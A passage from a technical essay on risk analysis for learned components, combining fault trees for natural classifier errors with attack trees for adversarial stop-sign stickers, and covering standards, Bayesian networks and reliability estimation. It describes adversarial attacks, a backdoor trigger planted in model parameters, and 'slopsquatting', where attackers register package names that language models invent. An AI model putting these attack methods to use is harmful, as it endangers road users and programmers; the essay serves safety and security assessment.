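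In Steiner's example of a single attack, the attacker needs to find a network port, imitate an authorised device and obtain a password. An attacker who manages the first step will almost certainly try the next, so the steps are not independent and multiplying their probabilities gives too low a result. Steiner and Liggesmeyer, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account*, recommend assigning probabilities only to whole attacks, not to their steps.

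Better data would solve some of these problems, but not the one Brown and Cox (2011) raise in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Attackers choose what to do after gathering information, including information that the defender does not have. The defender's experts may therefore be perfectly calibrated on what they know and still give the wrong probability. A low estimate can also make an attack more likely. If a carmaker rates stickers as improbable and therefore spends nothing on detecting them, stickers become a more attractive method.

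Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) argue in *Nature Plays with Dice – Terrorists Do Not* that a defender against chance should spend money where it removes the most expected damage, even if some sites stay exposed. An adversary will look for the exposed sites, so a defender against attack should first reduce the worst damage that an attack could still do. On this view, the two branches of the OR gate call for different decisions, and neither should be based on the sum of their probabilities.

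These arguments apply most strongly to the share of signs with stickers, and much less to the attack success rate, which describes what happens once someone has tried. They also apply more strongly to a few determined attackers than to widespread vandalism, which may be regular enough to predict from past counts. If thousands of people put stickers on signs every year, a city could estimate next year's number much as it estimates burglaries.

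Some researchers use probabilities all the same. Pekaric and colleagues turn a published score s, an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a given software vulnerability, into a constant rate:

λ = −ln(1 − s) / 30 days

A score of 0.1 corresponds to an average wait of about 285 days before a successful attack. The tools combine these rates with the failure rates of the drone's parts to calculate an average time until the top event. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to combine random failures with deliberate attacks, and they tell users to ignore the absolute figure and watch whether it rises or falls. Watching the change is a sensible way to compare two configurations of the same drone, but it would not show that a car meets a limit on its failure rate.

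Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg avoids estimating how often attackers strike by giving each fault leaf a probability and each attack leaf a cost, then calculating what an attacker could achieve at each level of spending. In his model, an attack step always succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. To represent a step that may fail, the analyst uses an AND gate to join it to a fault leaf with the right probability. The stickers would be an attack leaf with the cost of printing them, joined to a fault leaf with probability 0.5. If the attacker spends nothing, the vehicle has its ordinary 1 in a million chance of running the sign. If the attacker pays for the stickers, the chance at that sign rises to 0.5 × 0.01, or 1 in 200. Because the calculation leaves out how many such attackers exist, it cannot predict how often cars will run stop signs.

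### Probabilities for faults and ratings for attacks

Steiner gives fault leaves probabilities and attack leaves a likelihood on a coarse scale, for example 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, and does not convert one into the other. He argues that finer numbers for attacks would add "fictitious precision". Experts derive each likelihood from indicators weighted by importance, such as the cost of the attack, the attacker's motivation and the accessibility of the system.

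One scheme he cites rates motivation, capability, reachability and the unusualness of the equipment from 1 to 3 each and adds the ratings. A total of 4 to 6 is low, 7 to 9 medium, and 10 to 12 high. The scheme would need changes to be used for stop signs, because its reachability scale runs from "no network" to "public network", and a sign on a street corner would count as hard to reach.

Every minimal cut set then belongs to one of three types. A safety cut set contains only fault leaves, a security cut set only attack leaves, and a mixed cut set contains both. Each has a rating (P, L), in which P is the product of the probabilities of its fault leaves and L is the lowest likelihood among its attack leaves. The lowest counts because the attacker has to complete every step, including the hardest. A dash marks a value that does not exist. Steiner works through a controller whose output may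 become dangerously high:

| Minimal cut set | Type | Rating (P, L) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller malfunctions | Safety | (10⁻⁹, –) |
| Attacker finds a wired network port (2), imitates a device (3), obtains credentials (1) | Security | (–, 1) |
| Attacker finds the wireless network (3), breaks its key (1), obtains credentials (1) | Security | (–, 1) |
| Attacker falsifies the sensor value (1), and the controller has no error handling (10⁻⁷) | Mixed | (10⁻⁷, 1) |

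Steiner regards security cut sets as the least controllable type. Adding a safeguard that must also fail remedies this by turning a security cut set into a mixed one. He ranks two cut sets only when their probability and likelihood ratings agree on the order. If one has the higher probability and the other the higher likelihood, the analyst has to decide which matters more.

The top event has a rating too, and the dispute over the OR gate returns here. The probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)(1 − 10⁻⁷), or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. For the likelihood, the maximum of three low ratings is 1, which is low. Steiner also offers a rule that allows for several attackers or several attempts. It divides each rating by the top of the scale, combines the results as if they were probabilities, multiplies by the top of the scale again, and rounds up:

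3 × (1 − (2/3)³) ≈ 2.1, which rounds up to 3

Three attacks that experts consider unlikely are together rated highly likely. Steiner says this rule tends to overestimate on short scales and suggests calculating the maximum as well. In his example, the results of the two rules span the whole scale, so the engineer learns almost nothing from the combined rating, and the list of cut sets is more useful.

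The probability half of the rating is also easy to misread. Nearly all of the 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ comes from the mixed cut set, because the calculation leaves out the attack's likelihood, which amounts to treating the attack as certain. The two security cut sets add nothing to it. In the stop-sign tree, the natural cut set has the rating (10⁻⁶, –). If experts rate the likelihood of the stickers as low, the cut set with the attack has the rating (0.01, 1), and so does the top event, approximately. An engineer who read 0.01 as the probability that the car runs the sign would be wrong by a factor of about ten thousand.

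Steiner and Liggesmeyer's example of a painkiller pump shows the opposite danger. The pump has seven minimal cut sets, six of them made up of faults. In the seventh, an attacker plugs a cable into the pump and logs in without a password, a scenario that resembles a flaw in a real product. Both steps have the highest rating. The top event comes out at (10⁻⁷, 3), and the probability would be the same without the flaw. Anyone who checked only the probability against a limit of, say, one failure in a million would pass the pump.

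### How standards divide the work

The standards that carmakers follow have the same split. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and Nicoletti and colleagues list it among the standards that require fault trees. ISO 21448 covers a classifier that misreads a snowy sign although nothing has broken, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. If an attacker puts stickers on the sign, the misreading falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles.

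Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts trace the paths an attack could take, for which they may use attack trees, and rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. One way to rate feasibility considers the time, expertise and equipment the attacker would need. The rating is close to Steiner's coarse likelihood, except that it leaves out how much anyone wants to carry out the attack. The standard takes its ratings of harm to people from the severity classes in ISO 26262, so the safety and security teams share a scale for consequences but not for frequency. At the OR gate in the stop-sign tree, the safety team would supply an error rate and the security team a feasibility rating.

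Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes a similar division. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Its fifth covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including with inputs designed to make a model err. The article applies to cars only indirectly, because vehicle approval has its own legislation, but it shows that the law can impose separate duties for two causes of the same wrong output.

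ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, all in one document. It does not list attacks separately. One could describe a sticker-induced miss as an output insufficiency, because the term refers to what the component produces, regardless of anyone's intent. On that reading, the document would treat the miss much as a merged leaf does, while the analysis of the attacker would still belong to ISO/SAE 21434. These standards do not prevent an engineer from drawing one tree for both causes, but they assign the branches to different specialists with different methods.

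### Whether the branches are independent

Once the leaf is split, the usual calculation assumes that the natural miss and the attacked miss are independent, which the merged leaf did not require. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg makes this assumption explicitly for fault leaves. It may not hold here, because both misses occur in the same classifier and may result from the same weakness in it.

Assuming independence does little harm at the OR gate itself. However the two events depend on each other, the probability that at least one occurs lies between the larger of their probabilities and their sum. For the stop sign, that is between 1 and 1.005 in 10,000. The maximum, which was a poor rule for combining snow with stickers, is the lower limit here, reached only if every attacked miss happened in an encounter where the classifier would have missed the sign anyway. Even if 1 sign in 5,000 has been tampered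 with, dependence could change the result by no more than a factor of two, which is much less than the uncertainty about how many signs people tamper with.

The assumption does more harm when the analyst changes the tree. Suppose engineers retrain the classifier on snowy images and the natural error rate halves. The retraining has changed every parameter that the attack relies on, so the attack success rate may have fallen, or it may have risen, as it did for one attack on the clothing classifier after adversarial training. With two independent leaves, nothing in the diagram shows that the engineers should measure that rate again. Similarly, if a test shows that the classifier is weaker than they believed, they should perhaps revise their estimates for both leaves, but no event in the tree connects the two.

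## Separating the model's weakness from what triggers it

A third way of drawing the tree connects natural misses to attacked ones by treating the classifier's weakness as a cause in its own right. A weakness is a property of the model that makes it fail on certain inputs, for example a tendency to miss stop signs that are partly covered. A trigger is whatever brings such an input to the model. Snow can do that by chance, and a person with stickers can do it on purpose. The miss then has this structure:

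classifier misses the sign = weakness AND (natural trigger OR attack trigger)

Snow causes harm only when it covers a sign and the classifier handles covered signs badly. With the map check included, the tree has two minimal cut sets: {weakness, natural trigger, map check misses} and {weakness, attack trigger, map check misses}. The weakness is in both, much as one power supply served both units of the redundant computer. Retraining on snowy images now changes this shared leaf, so the engineers can see that they should remeasure the attack success rate as well as the natural error rate.

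### Insufficiencies, vulnerabilities and triggers

Safety engineers already make this distinction in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which pairs functional insufficiencies with triggering conditions. The insufficiency can be in the specification, for instance if nobody thought of temporary signs, or in the performance of a component such as the classifier. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, describes triggering conditions as specific conditions of a driving scenario that start a reaction of the system, which may end in a hazardous event.

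ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so the triggers it considers arise from chance or carelessness. According to ASAM, engineers have to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. A vehicle can meet the second requirement despite an unsafe scenario that almost never arises by chance, but an attacker who discovers that scenario can stage it repeatedly.

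Zeller used the standard's terms in fault trees. He tried the method on a small rover that measures distances with ultrasound, detects pedestrians with a neural network, and brakes to avoid collisions. His trees have a new kind of leaf called a "deficiency", which combines a weakness with the condition that triggers it. This keeps the tree small and loses little as long as chance is the only trigger. If an attacker can also exploit the weakness, the analyst would have to draw a second, unconnected leaf for it. Zeller lists the combined leaf as an open point and thinks separate elements suit some cases better.

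Security engineers arrived at a similar pair of concepts through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). This method works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out the consequences. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues extended the method to attacks and called it failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). They match each element of the safety analysis with one for security. A vulnerability corresponds to the cause of a failure. A threat agent, such as a criminal or an insider, corresponds to the random event that makes a part fail, but has a motive and a goal. They write that a vulnerability without a threat agent has no effect and that its risk is negligible.

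The attack rating by Schmittner and colleagues, the four-score scheme that Steiner cites, also separates the weakness from its trigger. Motivation and capability describe the attacker, while reachability and unusualness describe the system. An analyst can therefore raise the attacker's scores after a change in the political climate without changing the system's. Schmittner and colleagues also cite an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, which put three imitation industrial systems online as decoys and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. That count describes only the trigger, not the weaknesses of a real plant. They warn that nobody has calibrated their attack scores against failure probabilities.

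FMVEA has the right elements for the stop sign but keeps those for attacks separate from those for failures. In its diagram, a vulnerability and a threat agent together lead to an attack, while a failure cause leads to a failure by a separate path, and the paths meet only at the effect. That suits a machine whose bearings wear out and whose password is too short, because these flaws are unrelated. For the classifier, the analyst would have to enter "misses partly covered signs" twice, as a failure cause and as a vulnerability.

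The same is true of Steiner's trees. He represents a vulnerability by an input port, a connection point on the component, and the attack by an event in the separate attacker component. But he attaches the port to an OR gate beside the natural causes, so snow does not pass through the port. Connecting the snow to that port would give his tree a shared weakness. In *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, a recent proposal from Bosch for car chips, Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026) link safety and security numerically with correlation factors. A shared weakness would also explain why a failure and a threat are correlated.

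### The weakness as a common parent

A Bayesian network can show such a common cause directly. Each node in the network is a variable, and arrows run from causes, called parents, to effects. Each node has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of the system. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) describes how to convert any fault tree into such a network. Every event becomes a node that is either true or false. The probability of a basic event becomes the starting probability of its node, and a gate becomes a table. The table for an AND gate gives the output a probability of 1 of being true when all the inputs are true, and 0 otherwise.

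The tables of a Bayesian network can also hold values between 0 and 1, which suits a learned component better than a gate does. A classifier that is weak on covered signs still classifies most of them correctly, so the weakness makes a miss more likely but not certain. Given that a failure has occurred, Bayes' rule also yields new probabilities for its possible causes. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a University of Ottawa thesis, applies this to an object detector, with separate nodes for performance limitations and triggering conditions. Occlusion, where something partly hides the object, was the largest contributor to detection failures, with a probability of 58.72%, followed by bad weather at 45.76%. The two add up to more than 100% because one failure can involve both. An analyst could add an attacker to such a network as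 another trigger.

For the stop sign, the network needs a node for the weakness, a node for whether someone has tampered with the sign, and a node for the miss, which is a child of both. If a is the share of encounters with an attack, e the natural error rate and s the attack success rate, the probability of an error is

P(error) = (1 − a)e + a·s

This is the general form of the formula used to correct the merged leaf. Engineers estimate e from a sample of ordinary inputs and s from attempted attacks.

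In the stop-sign example, e is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1 in 2, so an attacked encounter is 5,000 times more likely to end in error than an ordinary one. This is why attacks and chance contributed equally when someone had tampered with 1 sign in 5,000. The factor of 5,000 also measures how much better the attacker is than chance at finding an input that the classifier gets wrong.

The shared weakness enters the formula through e and s. If p is the probability that the model has the weakness, each rate is an average over the two possibilities:

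e = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₀

s = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀

The subscript 1 marks the rate for a model with the weakness, and 0 marks the rate for a model without it. Because p appears in both lines, evidence about natural errors can change the estimate for attacks. How much it can change the estimate depends on the gap between s₁ and s₀.

### What twenty covered signs reveal

Suppose the engineers do not know whether their classifier is weak on partly covered signs and put the chance at 20%. The other numbers, again chosen for illustration, are these:

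| | Misses on naturally covered signs | Misses on tampered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier has the weakness | 10% | 90% |
| Classifier does not have it | 1% | 30% |

Before any test, the engineers should expect the classifier to miss 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% of naturally covered signs. They should expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of attacks to succeed. If 1 sign in 500 is partly covered, misses on these signs make up a little over half of the main example's natural error rate of 1 in 10,000.

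The engineers now drive past twenty different signs that snow or branches partly cover, and the classifier reads all of them. A classifier with the weakness would manage this with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and one without it with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the classifier has the weakness is now

(0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 0.036

The chance that the model is weak has fallen from 20% to 3.6%, and the expected attack success rate has fallen from 42% to 0.036 × 90% + 0.964 × 30%, or about 32%. This calculation holds only if the signs are different, because driving past one sign twenty times in the same light would add almost no evidence.

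More tests of this kind bring the expected attack success rate closer to 30% but never below it. After a hundred covered signs without an error, the engineers can be practically certain that the classifier lacks this weakness, but an attacker would still succeed with 30% of tampered signs by exploiting other weaknesses, which tests with snow and branches do not reveal.

The same evidence affects the other two trees differently. With independent split branches, the twenty signs would lower the natural error rate and leave the attack success rate at 42%. With a merged leaf, an analyst might reduce the attack success rate in the same proportion as the expected rate of natural misses, which fell from 2.8% to 1.3%. That would give an attack success rate of about 20%, which is lower than any number of natural tests could justify.

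Failures shift the estimates faster than successes do. If the classifier had missed the first covered sign, the chance of weakness would have risen from 20% to 71%, and the expected attack success rate to 73%. Tests with tampered signs are also much more informative than tests with naturally covered ones. If the engineers put stickers on one sign and the classifier still reads it, the chance of weakness falls to 0.02 / 0.58, or 3.4%, about as low as after it correctly reads twenty naturally covered signs. That test also lowers the expected rate of natural misses, because the same weakness makes both kinds of error more likely.

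These results depend on the probabilities in the table. If tampered signs fooled 85% of classifiers without the weakness instead of 30%, the twenty clean readings would lower the expected attack success rate only from 86% to 85%. Engineers can't tell from the network's structure which table is closer to the truth, so they have to measure how strongly the two kinds of error are correlated. Zeller acknowledged in 2023 that there was no method yet for quantifying deficiencies, although he suggested Bayesian networks as a possible one.

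### Names that language models invent

The link is much tighter for some attacks, because the attacker needs the model to make a natural error. Programmers build software from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that anyone can install by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. Ordinarily the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But if an attacker has already registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

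Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often the error occurs. They gave sixteen models programming tasks, half taken from Stack Overflow questions and half written by another model from descriptions of popular packages. To identify the packages the code required, they looked for installation commands in the output and asked the models directly, as a programmer might. They then checked the names against lists of all the packages in the two registries. The 576,000 code samples produced 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their packages and open models 21.7%.

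An attacker needs to know in advance which name a model will invent, so Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether the errors recur. They reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Names that never return are of little use to an attacker, but those that always return are a stable weakness that the attacker can find by putting ordinary questions to the same model.

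The tree for this attack needs an AND gate where the stop sign had an OR gate:

malicious code runs = model invents a name AND attacker has registered it AND programmer installs it

The invented name is a natural error, since the programmer asked an ordinary question and nobody tampered with the model. The attacker only changes the error's consequences. Putting "natural error" and "attack" under an OR gate would be logically wrong, and merging them into one leaf would leave out the attacker's registration of the name. Removing the natural error here also removes the attack, whereas a classifier that reads every snowy sign correctly may still misread one with stickers.

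Several defences work this way. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers, cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to cut it to zero by monitoring the model while it writes. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking each name against the registry, which seems simpler, fails against the attack because a name the attacker has registered does exist. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 of 823 package names from coding models as invented. Half of the flagged names did exist on PyPI, so a registry check would have passed them, but the detector flagged them because their descriptions looked suspicious.

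Newer models still make the error. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models in the earlier experiment. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Outsiders can't register four of the names because they lie in a part of npm that belongs to an organisation.

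Churilov also measured the attacker's side, which is rarely possible with stop signs. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (roughly 1%) were in a registry about six months later. One had carried malware. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them. A list of 104 of the names had become public by accident, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. Somebody had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, so the shares were almost equal. With so few published names, however, the comparison could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

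If a model invents 4% of the packages it recommends and somebody has registered 1% of the invented names, about 4 in 10,000 of its recommendations would be for one of those registered names. This calculation assumes that people register names regardless of how often models produce them. An attacker would choose the most frequent ones, so the true figure could be much higher. The danger therefore depends on how often a model repeats an invented name as well as on its overall error rate. At the same error rate, a model that keeps inventing one name is easier to exploit than a model that invents a different name every time, because an attacker can register the repeated name and expect the model to recommend it again.

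A harmless trial shows that the last step of the attack is realistic. In January 2026 the security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, an npm name that a language model had made up. His report, *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, found that 237 code repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it, because people had copied the instructions from one another without checking them. His empty package was soon being downloaded. Evidence of criminal use is weaker. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links a wave of almost 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours to names invented by models, but plausible names can also deceive human programmers. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found a related mistake, in which models often guess the owners of code repositories wrongly.

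### Naming a specific weakness

Critics can object that the shared weakness node is always true. Every current network gets some inputs wrong, so "the classifier has a weakness" has probability 1. An input that is certain to be true has no effect on an AND gate, so the tree reduces to the split branches of the previous design. By Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a probability of 1, so any number of covered signs would leave the node's probability unchanged.

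The objection is right about a node that stands for weakness in general. An analyst can avoid it by naming a specific weakness that a classifier may or may not have, such as missing 10% of partly covered signs instead of 1%. FMVEA tables are already this specific. Schmittner and colleagues divide vulnerabilities into hardware, software and network weaknesses and make them more specific at lower levels of the design. In their example of a test stand for engines, one entry is that the system does not verify the identity of its measuring devices, which would let an attacker pose as one. Engineers can check for this weakness and fix it.

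Nobody can list all the ways in which a large network fails, so some weaknesses will go unnamed. The covered-sign table accounts for these with the 30% of tampered signs that fool even a classifier without the named weakness. If that share is large compared with the effect of the named weakness, the extra node adds little, and an analyst may as well use split branches. A shared node is worth drawing when the engineers know of a weakness that both chance and an attacker can trigger and have some way of testing for it.

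The analyst also has to state how reachable the weakness is for each trigger, because it can differ between them. Snow exposes a weakness on covered signs a few times each winter, while a person with stickers can exploit it on any day. Some natural triggers, such as a heavy snowstorm that hides every sign in a town, are beyond any attacker's ability to produce. But an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in the model's parameters, such as a small yellow square that makes the classifier ignore a sign. The square may never appear on a road by chance, in which case the planted weakness would not change the natural error rate. The probability that such a weakness exists depends on who has had access to the model and its training data.

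## What a natural error rate measures

The natural error needs a probability no matter how the analyst draws the tree. The stop-sign example assumed a rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters, but an engineer with a real classifier has to estimate it.

### An average over the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the quantity as the probability of misclassification per random input, written λ:

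λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets the input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x, so λ is the same quantity as D(W) in the first section. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of a learned model in the same way, as the share of wrong responses to an endless series of random inputs.

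Nobody can sum over every possible image, but engineers can sort images into kinds of scene. If kind i makes up a share Opᵢ of the inputs, and the classifier errs on a share λᵢ of that kind, then

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

In the previous section's example, the classifier misses 1 stop sign in 10,000 overall. One sign in 500 is partly covered, and the classifier can be expected to miss 2.8% of those, which contributes 0.56 in 10,000 to the overall rate. The other signs account for the rest if the classifier misses about 1 in 23,000 of them. In a snowier town, where 1 sign in 50 is partly covered, the same classifier would miss about 6 signs in 10,000.

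A test therefore measures λ only if its inputs occur in the same proportions as in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers reports 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by reweighting their results to that ratio.

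The fault leaf in the stop-sign tree needs a rate that counts only missed signs, but λ as defined above also counts speed-limit signs that the classifier mistakes for stop signs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined records that count misses and false alarms together. They calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor's stated evidence could justify. In one scenario, a safety monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. The analysis that distinguished the two types of failure then required about 10 trillion further successes to restore 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the analyses that ignored the types.

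### Estimating the rate cell by cell

Zhao and colleagues turn the sum into a four-step procedure. They demonstrate it on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes.

First, they divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. They rely on the observation that, in real image datasets, images of different classes are always at least a certain distance apart. They estimate this distance from the data and obtain a grid of 250 by 250 cells.

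Next, the engineers estimate how often an input falls into each cell. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small smooth hump on every data point and adding up the humps. The method needs no labels, so for a car they could use ordinary camera recordings.

The third step is to estimate the error within each cell. A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from that data. An empty cell takes the label the network itself gives most often to random points in it. If a cell contains conflicting labels, Zhao and colleagues set its error to 100%. For the other cells, they draw random points and count how many the network gets wrong.

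Finally, they multiply each cell's error by its share of the inputs and add the products. Each estimate has a variance, and these combine into a variance V for λ. The upper limit at 97.5% confidence is the estimate of λ plus 1.96 times the square root of V.

For the points in the square, the procedure estimated λ at 0.49%, compared with an error of 1.8% on an ordinary test set. An unweighted average over the cells gave 0.30%. The weighted estimate is higher because the network errs mostly near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most frequent. The reported upper limit, 0.4899%, looks too low. With the table's V of 0.000004, the formula gives a limit of about 0.88%, so either the V column holds standard deviations or the limit is wrong. The estimate may also be too low, because the network supplies the label for each empty cell, and if it is consistently wrong throughout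 a cell, those errors are not counted. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about empty cells fails in regions where the network does worse than chance.

Images have far too many possible cells to examine them all, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second network and examined only the most probable cells. λ was 3.7% for handwritten digits, against a test error of 2.4%, and 23.4% for small colour photographs, against 8.5%. The procedure also tests slightly altered versions of each image, and the networks were much less reliable on these. They gave no uncertainty for the image results.

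Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method by sampling cells at random to give an uncertainty for images too. They also used λ in a fault tree for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. The tree's top event is the loss of a safe distance, and misclassification is one of the basic events. Engineers can work down such a tree from the risk they can tolerate to the error rate the classifier must achieve. In the stop-sign tree, if the limit for the top event is 1 in a million and the map check misses 1 sign in 100, the classifier's error rate can be at most 1 in 10,000.

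Zhao and colleagues assume that the data come from the operational profile, but developers often collect equal numbers of each class instead. They also treat the estimates for different cells as independent, which they say is hard to justify. Their open questions include how to estimate a profile over high-dimensional inputs, how to label new inputs correctly, and how inputs vary naturally within a small region. Dong and colleagues list almost the same questions.

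Later researchers have mostly worked on the profile. Wiesbrock builds it from knowledge of the environment, using automatic trains as the example. The engineer lists the weather, track types and signals that a train may meet, states how common each is, and describes how they depend on one another. An algorithm then fills in the probabilities of the combinations. The engineer should keep dividing the scenes until each kind is likely to have a uniform failure rate, though Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically.

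*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the profile to language models, for which it is a distribution over the requests that people make. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended largely on the assumed mix of the two. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes that a reliability claim must name its users. Even a single task can be too coarse a category, because a request can take many forms. Zhao cites an experiment in which varying only the prompt's format changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

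Users' records give the shares only approximately. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to express this uncertainty. The assessor chooses the weight s of prior opinion but does not specify its content. If m of M recorded inputs are of one kind, that kind's expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). Suppose 2 of 1,000 recorded stop signs were partly covered. With s = 2, the share lies between 0.2% and 0.4%, and the classifier's natural error rate lies between 1.0 and 1.6 in 10,000.

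### How many error-free tests a rate needs

If the true error rate is p, a test of n inputs drawn independently from the profile contains no error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that an error-free test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 draws without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 47,000 draws in total. A car that meets ten stop signs an hour would take 3,000 hours to collect 30,000 draws.

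A classifier whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the error-free test only one time in twenty. A classifier would need a true error rate of about 1 in 43,000 to have an even chance of passing.

The fault tree reduces the amount of testing. To show directly that the vehicle runs fewer than 1 stop sign in a million, engineers would need three million encounters without a failure. Instead they can test the classifier on 30,000 signs and the map check on 300, then multiply the resulting limits on the two failure rates. They can then be about 90% confident that both limits hold, and the product is valid only if the classifier and the map check fail independently.

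Engineers can also draw difficult inputs more often than they occur in use, then give them less weight in the estimate, a technique called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model's answers. The researchers altered the model to give harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Each probability describes the model's random answers to one fixed query, so estimating a rate for all users would still require a profile of their queries.

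### Errors in the rate without an attacker

The limit of 3/n assumes that the test inputs come from the profile the vehicle will meet. When the car moves to the snowier town, 30,000 error-free draws from the old roads no longer support the rate. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant changes in the software or its environment.

A test set may also omit a type of scene altogether. Suppose that 1 stop sign in 5,000 is a temporary one at roadworks, that the classifier misses half of these, and that whoever collected the images avoided roadworks. These misses add 1 in 10,000 to the true error rate but don't appear in the measured one. Collecting more images in the same way would not help, but a random sample of 30,000 stop signs from real roads would include about six temporary ones.

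Counting camera frames as separate tests causes a larger error. A camera taking 30 frames a second records 150 images of the same sign during a five-second approach, so 30,000 images may come from only 200 approaches. If the frames in each approach succeed or fail together, the test has 200 independent draws and can only show that the error rate is below 1.5%, which is 150 times the rate the engineers wanted to show.

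Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident an assessor can be in a classifier when the assessor doubts that its results are independent. In their model, each result may depend on the previous one. As error-free results accumulated, the lowest justifiable confidence that the failure rate was below 1% first rose, then fell towards zero. A very long run without errors can mean either that the classifier is good or that conditions stayed easy for a long time.

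### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

Developers of language models face an extreme version of the test-size problem. They typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from a small number of queries to a larger one. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer nine hundred times and a harmful one the next time. The paper calls the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability is informative even when every answer in the test was harmless, unlike a count of failures.

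Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

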